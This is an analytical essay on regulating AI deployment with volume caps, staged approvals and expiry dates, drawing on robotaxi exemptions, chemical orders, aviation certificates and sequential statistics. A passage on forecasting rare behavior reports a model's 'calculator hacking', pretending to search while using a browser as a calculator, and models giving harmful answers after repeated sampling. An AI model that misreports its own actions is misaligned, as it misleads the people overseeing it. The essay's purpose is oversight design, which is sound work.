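The first tenfold cut in the number of users removes most of the accidents but almost none of the misuse risk. A catastrophe becomes unlikely only when the cap falls to about 1,000 users, and even that assumes the developer admits people at random. A determined misuser will apply early and more than once. If this makes misusers ten times as common among the people admitted, the risk at 1,000 users rises to nearly 10 percent.

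Screening users reduces risk more than lowering the cap does. If checks on identity and purpose keep out 99 percent of the people who would misuse the system, 100,000 screened users carry the same 1 percent risk as 1,000 unscreened ones. This is the main argument for approving customers one at a time, as happened with some frontier models in 2026.

Once users have been admitted, a limit on tokens or agent-hours per account restrains some kinds of misuse more than others. It holds back a fraudster who needs to send thousands of messages, but it may not stop somebody building a weapon, who may need only a few good answers.

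### Vehicle exemptions count production

Zoox holds its exemption under a regulation called Part 555, which lets manufacturers apply on four grounds. Three of them, including the one Zoox used, allow up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for up to two years. An exemption on the fourth ground, economic hardship, lasts up to three years and is open only to companies that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their most recent year of production. For hardship exemptions, Congress limited the size of the company instead of the number of exempt vehicles.

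The two-year limit applies to manufacturing. According to NHTSA's guidance, vehicles built under an exemption remain subject to its terms for life. If Zoox's exemption ended in 2028, the company would have to stop building exempt vehicles, but those already on the road could stay there. The fleet can therefore keep growing under a constant cap. With a renewal every two years, a company could build 25,000 vehicles in a decade without exceeding its cap. A regulator that wants to limit how many vehicles operate at any time has to set a separate limit.

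NHTSA has applied two kinds of cap to Zoox. In August 2025, it let the company demonstrate its robotaxis on public roads, but only the individual vehicles listed in an appendix. Companies cannot charge for rides under that program, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The 2026 exemption instead limited the number of vehicles and allowed fares. NHTSA has also changed its rules so that an exemption can include vehicles built before the grant, which could let a company move a demonstration fleet into commercial service. NHTSA is now reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle without a human driver on board.

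Vehicles are unusually easy to count. The U.S. Code requires each exempt vehicle to carry a permanent label that identifies the standards it doesn't meet. An AI session leaves no comparable record unless the developer keeps reliable logs.

NHTSA limits more than the number of Zoox vehicles. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems perform better than a compliant vehicle's, but that the agency still wants to make sure the driving software operates appropriately. NHTSA oversees that software through the operational authorizations, which can limit where the vehicles run and what they may do. For AI, a regulator could similarly cap agent-hours and restrict agents to a list of permitted tools.

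Some members of Congress have sought a much higher ceiling. In February 2026, a House subcommittee forwarded a version of H.R. 7389, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), that would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and the maximum term to five years. Together, these changes would have let a company that put its full allowance on the road at the start of every year accumulate 1.35 million vehicle-years over one term, 180 times the 7,500 possible under the present limits. The bill would also have treated a complete application as approved if NHTSA did not decide within a year, compared with the roughly ten months the agency took to decide on Zoox's application.

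The bill no longer seems to include those changes. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated May 19, lists no section on general exemptions in its table of contents. The committee approved the bill 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*.

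A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would let manufacturers build vehicles without manual controls, so fewer of them would need an exemption. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Manufacturers would have to maintain a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). In June, Holland & Knight (2026) thought it unclear whether the committee would agree on a broader automated-vehicle law.

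### California's cap on cars in operation

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues autonomous vehicle permits in stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then deploys to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission separately authorizes passenger service.

In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and Waymo to operate throughout San Francisco at all hours. Just over a week later, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*. The DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* describes a request, though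 press accounts sometimes call it an order.

This cap counted cars in operation at the same time, so Cruise could comply quickly by leaving cars in the garage. Lowering a production cap would not have affected cars already built. The separate limits for day and night also let the DMV restrict Cruise more when streets are busier. The reduction had no end date and was to last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken corrective action, so lifting it depended on evidence.

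Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of crashes, but it does not make any car safer. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with "no set time" for the suspension (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The two agencies had also taken conflicting positions. San Francisco had asked the commission to make companies meet safety requirements before expanding, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission authorized the expansion anyway, and the DMV asked for a cut within days. Two AI regulators sharing authority over the same system would need to agree in advance on who sets the cap.

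### Chemical orders tie the ceiling to a test

US chemical regulators can require a company to complete specified tests before it exceeds a volume cap, a condition that neither Zoox nor Cruise faced. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it can issue an order that lets production begin but caps the total amount the company can make until it submits the test results.

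Suppose an order caps total production at 100,000 kilograms until the company completes a toxicity study that takes a year. A company making 40,000 kilograms a year would reach the cap after two and a half years, so it would have to start the study within 18 months to avoid stopping production. If production doubled, it would reach the cap in 15 months and would have to start the study within three. The company therefore has to produce the evidence sooner when exposure grows faster, which wouldn't happen under a fixed deadline.

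The chemical ceiling is also cumulative. A company uses up its allowance for good, so keeping output flat only delays the test, whereas Zoox's allowance renews every 12 months regardless of what anyone has learned. A chemical company can still avoid the test by stopping production just short of the ceiling, but then people will have been exposed to a risk that nobody studied. An order should therefore set the first ceiling low enough that a successful product is certain to reach it.

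An AI regulator could copy this design with little change. It might allow an office agent to work for 10 million agent-hours, and require the developer to submit a completed study of data loss before the agent works beyond that cap. The regulator would also need the power to keep the cap in place if the study found serious harm or was too poor to interpret. Otherwise the developer could satisfy the condition by submitting any study, whatever its findings or quality.

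These orders bind only the company that receives them, so another company could in principle make the same chemical without a cap. The EPA addresses this with significant new use rules, which can classify production above the set volume as a new use. Any other manufacturer then has to notify the agency before exceeding that volume.

### Deciding what counts as the same system

An AI model may change every week, so a regulator has to decide whether its approval covers the model, a product built on the model, or the company, and what kind of update requires a new approval. Evidence about a chemical, by contrast, stays relevant because the molecule does not change.

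Approving a specific model is precise, because a fingerprint of its weights identifies the exact version. But Ball argues that the model is a poor basis for regulation. Developers update weights almost weekly, and future models may learn continually. Rules that identify models by a technical threshold also become outdated. Reasoning models get much of their ability from extra training after the initial stage. They were clearly at the frontier, but several thresholds written before they appeared would have missed them. A threshold that covers only leading companies today will cover many smaller ones later. Ball would regulate the company instead, including its internal models and research practices.

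His argument is strong for duties such as security and incident reporting, but weaker for a cap. If a company had one allowance for everything it makes, it could move that allowance from a product with a good record to one with none, and the risk would change while the total the regulator sees stayed the same.

Approving products deals with this problem, and it takes into account that the same model is more dangerous when it can move money than when it only answers questions. The drawback is that a hundred products may share one faulty model. Vehicle regulators already consider more than the individual vehicle for this reason. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company Avride after crashes in Texas. Covington reports that the investigation concerns the driving system's competence at tasks such as changing lanes and responding to stationary objects.

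A workable arrangement would make the company responsible, set a cap for each product, and record which model version each product uses. If a fault appeared in one version, the regulator could then lower the cap on every product that used that version.

Regulators need to decide which updates require a new approval. If every update does, no version stays in use long enough to produce much evidence, and companies may put off security fixes. Without any such requirement, the regulator ends up renewing approval for a system that nobody uses any more. Under NHTSA's guidance, the exemption stays in place while the software develops, but the company requests a modified authorization for changes such as new operating locations or new vehicle capabilities. NHTSA suggests, but does not require, that a company applying for renewal describe any hardware or software changes since the previous exemption.

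For AI, an update could trigger a fresh review if it:

- raises the system's score on a test of dangerous capability by more than an agreed amount
- gives the system new tools or permissions
- removes or weakens a safeguard
- opens the system to a new group of users or a new kind of task

The developer should measure changes against the version that the regulator approved, not against the previous version. Suppose the trigger is a 5 percent rise in a test score and each weekly update raises the score by 1 percent. No single update would trigger a review, but after a year the score would be 68 percent higher.

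### Caps for one company and caps for everyone

A cap on each company doesn't limit total exposure if more companies can enter. The District of Columbia bill that Rogers describes would allow 200 automated vehicles per operator, so five operators could run 1,000. The ceiling in Part 555 likewise applies to each exemption. A regulator worried about total exposure could divide a fixed total among companies, but it would then have to decide how much to reserve for newcomers. The regulator should at least count companies under common ownership together, or a developer could double its allowance by setting up a subsidiary.

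An approval can also cover companies other than the one that requested it. In January 2026, the truck developer Aurora obtained a temporary waiver from federal rules on warning lights. Covington reports that FMCSA extended the waiver to any other operator that seeks it. This is fair to competitors, but total exposure then depends on how many of them apply.

Voluntary caps do not limit companies that stay out. NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary program for automated vehicles in June 2026, noting industry comments that suggested few companies would take part. Ball's scheme for AI is also voluntary, but developers that join and are certified by government-licensed private bodies would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A regulator could offer similar protection to developers that accept a cap, although injured people would bear the losses if the cap was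 too loose.

### Use that escapes the cap

The simplest way around a user cap is to open several accounts. Checking identity documents and payment details makes this harder but reduces privacy somewhat. Resale is a larger gap, because one approved customer may build an app on a model and serve a million people while the developer's records show a single customer. The approval should therefore require customers to report their own users, and should count those users toward the cap.

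People can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its R1 model. A thousand accounts each collecting 500 answers a day would gather that many in under two days. The copy may be weaker than the original, but the cap does not cover it. Limits per account help only if the developer can recognize coordinated accounts.

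How far uncapped rivals abroad weaken a cap depends on how much use they attract and how risky their systems are. Let s be the share of displaced use that moves to a rival, and r the rival's risk per unit of use relative to the capped system. Then

share of the displaced harm actually avoided = 1 − s × r

If 60 percent of displaced use moves to an equally risky rival, the cap avoids only 40 percent of the harm it appears to avoid. If the rival is twice as risky, the cap increases harm by 20 percent of that amount. Common rules across countries reduce this problem. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with the support of the United States, China and the European Union. Covington points out that the regulation will not have legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes its own rule.

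Released weights are the hardest case for a volume cap because, once they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as they like, and the developer can neither count nor recall the copies. Ball notes that developers of open models often can't monitor use, and that anyone with the weights can remove safeguards, frequently with little computing power. In 2025 he still thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but he accepted that this could change with later models.

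Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as approving it fully and permanently, because the cap and the end date become meaningless. A regulator can cap use of the model while it runs only on its developer's servers, and allow the developer to publish the weights once the evidence supports unlimited use.

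## Calculating how large a cap should be and when to raise it

A cap has to be low enough to limit the harm from a bad system and high enough for the regulator to learn whether the system is bad. Once the regulator has chosen what to count, it can calculate both limits. The running example is an office agent that can edit a customer's files. The regulator counts sessions and treats a session as harmful if the agent destroys files.

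### The harm ceiling and the evidence floor

Suppose the regulator will accept an expected harm of at most B during the trial. Let p be a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a session does harm, and h the cost of each harmful session. N sessions then cause expected harm of N × p × h, which gives an upper limit:

harm ceiling: N ≤ B ÷ (p × h)

If the acceptable expected loss B is $1 million, the chance p of a harmful failure is 1 in 100,000 per session and the average loss h per failure is $5,000, the ceiling is B/(p × h), or 20 million sessions. The estimate of p should be pessimistic because nobody knows the true rate before the trial.

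The lower limit comes from a statistical shortcut, the rule of three. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that N independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. After N sessions without harm, the regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/N. To rule out a rate p*, it needs

evidence floor: N ≥ 3 ÷ p*

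Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1 million takes 3 million clean sessions, so any cap between 3 million and 20 million would work here.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the same rule for estimating the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers planned for 1,250 patients because they thought they could recruit that many within two years. If none had liver problems, the rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in this population, so they added comparison groups. An AI regulator would also need a comparison group if people who work without the agent lose files too.

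Suppose 10,000 people each use the agent for 20 sessions a day over 90 days, for a total of 18 million sessions, just under the ceiling. If none causes harm, the rate of harmful sessions is probably below 1 in 6 million. At a billion sessions a day, that limit would still allow about 167 harmful sessions daily. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't show that. Ruling out more than one a day would take 3 billion harmless sessions, which the 10,000 users would need 41 years to complete.

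A count of zero is also weak evidence if nobody searched properly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers tried to detect harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the developer detects only half of all harmful sessions, the bound in the example weakens from 1 in 6 million to 1 in 3 million. If it detects every harmful session and finds one, the bound is about 1 in 3.8 million.

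### When no cap is both safe and informative

Suppose the agent could also cause a hospital outage costing $50 million, and the pessimistic rate is 1 in 100 million sessions. With the same $1 million limit on expected harm, the ceiling is 2 million sessions. Ruling out that rate would take 300 million sessions, so the floor is 150 times the ceiling. No cap within the harm limit would allow enough sessions to determine whether the agent is safe enough.

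A trial long enough to rule out a given rate of harmful events is also long enough for a system with that rate to cause three of them on average. The regulator therefore has to be willing to accept about three events, however rare they are.

A series of trials can help if the regulator can accept that many. Each clean trial lowers the pessimistic rate, which raises the ceiling for the next one. Putting 3/N into the ceiling formula gives

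next ceiling = N × B ÷ (3 × h)

where N is the number of clean sessions so far and B is the harm that the regulator will accept in the next trial. For lost files, the ceiling could rise up to 67-fold after a clean trial. For hospital outages, it would be 150 times smaller than the trial just completed, so the regulator could never expand.

The regulator can then reduce h instead. A trial becomes possible again if the company keeps the agent away from critical systems, so that no single failure can cost more than about $333,000. Otherwise the regulator has to rely on laboratory tests and safeguards, or refuse approval.

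Calculations of a cap should not assume that safeguards fail independently. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and a second AI model misses one failure in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million tasks only if their errors are independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the true rate can be much higher. In experiments, programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independent programs would, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program.

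### How far a safe record supports wider use

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has seen a program run for a time t₀ without failure and knows nothing else about it. For this observer,

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

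After 1,000 clean hours, the program has only an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. To have an even chance of another billion clean hours, it would need to have already run cleanly for a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same formula, the office agent has a 1 in 11 chance of completing another 180 million sessions without harm after 18 million clean ones. A regulator that raises a cap tenfold after a clean trial should therefore expect some harm, unless it has other reasons for confidence.

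A developer's record with earlier products adds only limited evidence about a new one. If all n of its previous products met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next one will too, which is 90 percent after eight successes. Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

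The best-known calculation of this kind is about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that proving their reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The average US driver has about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they match that rate. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

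At that pace, Zoox's 105 demonstration vehicles would need about 12 years, and the 2,500 that Zoox may build in a year would need about six months. Fleets have grown since 2016, when Kalra knew of none as large as 100 vehicles. But *CUBICS* (2026) still describes proving the absence of rare catastrophic events by mileage alone as impractical.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, set a more modest goal. They do not try to prove a low failure rate over a product's lifetime, but calculate how much further a safe record allows it to run. The regulator starts with a confidence P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. It then assumes the worst about how a faulty system would behave, which is why they call the method conservative. If k is the amount of future use as a multiple of past use, confidence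 in a future without accidents is at least

the minimum over x of [P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x]

Here x is the probability that a faulty system would have got through the past period safely. The numerator is the probability that the record stays clean to the end of the future period, and the denominator is the probability that it is clean so far. With P at 90 percent and k at 5, the worst case is when x is about 70 percent, and the regulator can then be 94 percent confident that the record will stay clean through the future period.

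| Initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Future use supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past use |
| 82% | equal to past use |
| 90% | 3 times past use |
| 92% | 5 times past use |
| 93% | 10 times past use |

Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a company tests one vehicle for a month, then three vehicles for a month, then nine for a month. If each safe record supports three times as much further driving, these 13 vehicle-months support another 39, which would last the nine vehicles 4.3 months. A growing fleet would use up this allowance faster. If a safe record supports five times as much further use, one safe year covers five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for one that grows steadily from zero. This matters for production caps like Zoox's, which let the fleet keep growing.

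The method depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from tests and safeguards. Bishop and colleagues report that a regulator with 90 percent initial confidence that a car is 100 times safer than required needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. But safety assessments can be wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. In an example from Strigini (2025), there is a 90 percent chance that the failure rate is 1 in 10 million and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the assessment is wrong.

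A single accident wipes out the confidence built up by this method, so the method suits harms that should never happen, but not lost files, which even a good agent will occasionally cause. It also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that carries over evidence from before a change if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. A developer that updates its model every week would have to supply such a reason for each update.

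### Why 18 million sessions are not 18 million tests

The rule of three treats every session as a separate test. But people tend to bring an agent the same files and the same kinds of request. If it handles someone's spreadsheets safely on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, and the regulator learns little from the repeat. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective sample = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

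Here m is the number of sessions per user, and ρ is the correlation between two sessions by the same user, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always turn out the same way. In the trial, each user has 1,800 sessions. If ρ is only 0.01, the 18 million sessions are equivalent to about 950,000 independent ones. The bound weakens from 1 in 6 million to about 1 in 316,000, and the number of harmful sessions that could occur at a billion sessions a day rises from 167 to almost 3,200. If ρ were 1, the trial would amount to 10,000 tests, one per user.

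Spreading the use over more people helps a lot. A million users with 18 sessions each would also produce 18 million sessions, but these would be equivalent to about 15.4 million independent ones. However, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to misuse the agent.

This correction doesn't help when conditions change for everyone. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. AI use also shifts over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the deployed system may explain some of this. A trial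 should therefore run long enough, and with enough kinds of customer, to include the conditions the regulator expects later.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Developers can also estimate how often a model will misbehave before anyone sees it happen in use. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single try, and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries at each.

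Running that many tries takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence about similar ones.

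Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a set of test requests to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer. They estimate the probability p of a harmful answer to each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when people trying to misuse the system adapt.

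In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves to forecast its behavior after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

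Outside auditors can base their forecasts on public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that such forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely linked to agents, so these forecasts are a weak basis for approving an office agent.

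Forecasts are most useful for choosing p in the harm ceiling. OpenAI's simulation can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If it finds no destroyed files, a cautious regulator might use 1 in 200,000 as the forecast, treating each message as a session for simplicity. Multiplying by 20, to allow for an error like the one for calculator hacking, gives a pessimistic rate of 1 in 10,000. This lowers the ceiling from 20 million sessions to 2 million, below the 3 million needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1 million. At the pessimistic rate, the expected harm from an 18-million-session trial is $9 million, so the regulator should start with a smaller trial.

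### Why repeated checks need stricter thresholds

A company that narrowly fails a review will want another soon, but each review gives an unsafe system a new chance to pass by luck. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated testing raises the chance of error when two treatments are equally good. A single test at the 5 percent level wrongly finds a difference 5 percent of the time. If researchers test the accumulating data five times, the chance of at least one such error rises to 14 percent, and with ten tests it reaches 19 percent. The chance rises faster if each test uses only new data. At the same 5 percent error rate per review, a regulator that let a company restart its count after each harmful session would approve an unsafe system within five attempts about 23 percent of the time.

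*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds the same problem in the kind of experiment software companies use to compare versions of a product. The error rate rose above 8 percent with two looks at the data and above 11 percent with four.

Group-sequential designs correct for this by setting stricter thresholds in advance. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. A threshold of 2.21 percent for three looks, or 1.58 percent for five, keeps the overall error at 5 percent. The O'Brien–Fleming version is much stricter at first. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, the size of the result it requires falls with the square root of the information collected. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for an intensive care trial, sets thresholds of 0.15, 1.81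 and 4.37 percent for its three analyses. The two extra looks raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560. For an AI system, this design would allow early expansion only on overwhelming evidence.

The schedule can still change if an incident makes an early review necessary. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that researchers may change the number and timing of looks at the data as long as they decided beforehand how to spread the permitted error over the trial.

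Other tests stay valid no matter how often the results are checked. They grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control in the Second World War. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that his test never became common in medicine, possibly because it can go on forever without reaching a decision. A regulator can prevent this by setting a cap.

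To apply the idea to the agent, let p₀ be the rate of harm that the regulator wants to rule out, and compare it with a rate one tenth as high. After N sessions, x of them harmful, the evidence in favor of the lower rate is

ratio = 0.1^x × e^(0.9 × p₀ × N)

Every clean session raises the ratio slightly, and every harmful one cuts it by a factor of ten. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the ratio does not grow on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The regulator can therefore check every day and raise the cap as soon as the ratio reaches 20, which happens when

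N ≥ (3.33 + 2.56 × x) ÷ p₀

Ruling out a rate of 1 harmful session in 1 million takes 3.33 million sessions if none is harmful, and another 2.56 million for each harmful one. A single check at the end would need 3 million sessions, none harmful, so being able to check at any time requires only 11 percent more sessions.

### A three-stage plan

The regulator can now write a full plan for the office agent before the trial begins. It accepts up to $1 million of expected harm in each stage and starts from the pessimistic rate of 1 in 10,000. Users average 100 sessions per stage with a correlation of 0.01, so only about half of the sessions count as independent evidence, and the regulator doubles the number of sessions in the formula above. The agent has no access to hospital systems or any other system where one failure could be catastrophic.

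| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic rate of harm at the start | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Cap on sessions | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
| Daily limit | 22,000 | 220,000 | 2.2 million |
| Rate to rule out before moving up | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Sessions needed if none is harmful | 670,000 | 6.7 million | 67 million |
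| Sessions needed if one is harmful | 1.2 million | 12 million | 118 million |
| Sessions needed if two are harmful | 1.7 million | 17 million | 169 million |

The same rules apply in every stage:

- **Move up** when the agent has completed the number of sessions in the table. The regulator first waits 30 days for late reports, because customers may not notice missing files immediately.
- **Stay** after three to five harmful sessions. The company can use the rest of its cap but cannot move up, since with three harmful sessions it would need more sessions than the cap allows.
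- **Go down** at the sixth harmful session. The company returns to the previous stage's daily limit at once, or stops if it is in stage 1.
- **Suspend** the agent if a single session does more than $100,000 of damage, because the estimate of $5,000 per harmful session can then no longer be trusted.

An agent with no harmful sessions could complete all three stages in about six months. If an agent's true rate of harmful sessions is one tenth of the rate that a stage has to rule out, and harmful sessions occur independently, it has about an 82 percent chance of moving up. Even if it uses the whole cap, it has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching six harmful sessions, which would require it to move down.

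An unsafe agent goes down quickly. If the true rate in stage 2 is 1 in 100,000, the sixth harmful session comes after about 600,000 sessions on average, or less than three days. By then the agent has done around $30,000 of damage, compared with $1 million if it had used the whole cap. These figures assume prompt reporting. If customers took 30 days to report lost files, the damage would reach about $360,000 before the regulator knew of the sixth case.

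After a failed stage, the company has to find the cause and restart its count of clean sessions from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new and worse fault, so clean sessions from before the fix are not enough. Because each retry gives an unsafe system another chance to pass, the regulator halves the permitted error at each new attempt, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. This keeps the total error below 10 percent however often the company tries. In stage 2, the first retry would need 8.2 million clean sessions instead of 6.7 million.

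If the agent passes stage 3, it probably causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10 million sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, at most about one customer a day would lose files, at a cost of $5,000. At a billion sessions a day, 100 customers a day could lose files, at a cost of $500,000, so the regulator might approve 10 million sessions a day but keep the cap below a billion.

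## Setting the expiry date and what happens when it passes

Under the three-stage plan, an office agent moves up once it has completed enough sessions. An agent that few people use could stay in stage 1 for years without passing or failing. An end date prevents this. Besides setting the date, the regulator must decide how early the company has to apply for renewal, what happens if nobody decides in time, and how the company shuts the system down after a refusal. An event, such as a change to the system, could also end the term.

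Aviation regulators have dealt with most of these choices, because nobody can show that a new aircraft is safe without flying it.

### Experimental aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives most airliners and private planes a standard airworthiness certificate. It has no end date and, under eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration*, stays valid as long as the owner keeps the aircraft registered in the United States and maintains it properly. Aircraft without a standard certificate are covered by experimental certificates, which the FAA issues for stated purposes. eCFR's *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists these purposes, including research, flights to show that a design complies with the rules, crew training, market surveys, exhibition and air racing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required applicants planning an experiment to estimate the time or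 number of flights it would take and to specify the areas where they would fly.

FAA certificates for research, showing compliance, crew training and market surveys last three years, unless the agency sets a shorter period. They lasted one year under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). The FAA lengthened the term in July 2025 as part of a wider reform, which its *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* describes as mainly about light-sport aircraft. A manufacturer that takes six years to develop an airplane now has to renew its certificate once instead of five times.

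To get a standard certificate for an experimental aircraft, the manufacturer has to use its experimental flights to show that the design meets the airworthiness standards. Flying safely until the term runs out is not enough. If the FAA agrees that the design meets the standards, it issues a type certificate, and each aircraft that matches the approved design and is in safe condition can then get a standard certificate. For most designs, FAA rules require at least 150 hours of flights to test function and reliability, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. By the rule of three, even 300 hours without a failure only shows that failures probably happen less than once in 100 hours, so the FAA has to rely on engineering analysis and other tests to rule out the rarest failures.

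Experimental certificates for exhibition, air racing and amateur-built aircraft have no end date unless the FAA sets one for good cause. Their owners are not trying to sell a design, so they have no later approval to work toward. FAA rules instead limit use permanently. Owners generally can't carry paying passengers and need permission to fly over densely populated areas. An AI regulator could similarly approve a research tool with no end date but permanently ban its commercial use.

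New experimental aircraft also go through a stage that ends after a set amount of use. Hoeltken's *The 10,000 Hour Flight Test Programme* notes that each one completes 25 to 40 hours of flight testing under FAA limits, and argues that it therefore gets more scrutiny than a certificated aircraft of the same family. That is true of the individual aircraft, whose test flights can reveal its builder's mistakes. But 40 hours without a problem give very little evidence about rare faults in the design. For AI, a similar test at each new customer could catch a badly configured agent, but it couldn't replace a large trial of the model.

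A light-sport certificate has no fixed expiry date, but it lasts only while the aircraft has no unsafe condition and keeps its original configuration, apart from authorized alterations.

### Rockets and drones

Under eCFR's *Part 437—Experimental Permits*, an experimental permit for a reusable suborbital rocket lasts one year, with no cap on the number of launches. A company can choose a permit instead of a full license, according to FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets*, but only to develop a vehicle, to show that it qualifies for a license, or to train a crew.

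The FAA limits the danger mainly by controlling where the rockets fly. The point where the rocket would come down must always lie within an agreed area, away from dense population and heavy traffic. The company also can't carry people or cargo for payment, so it has a commercial reason to get a license instead of renewing its permit every year.

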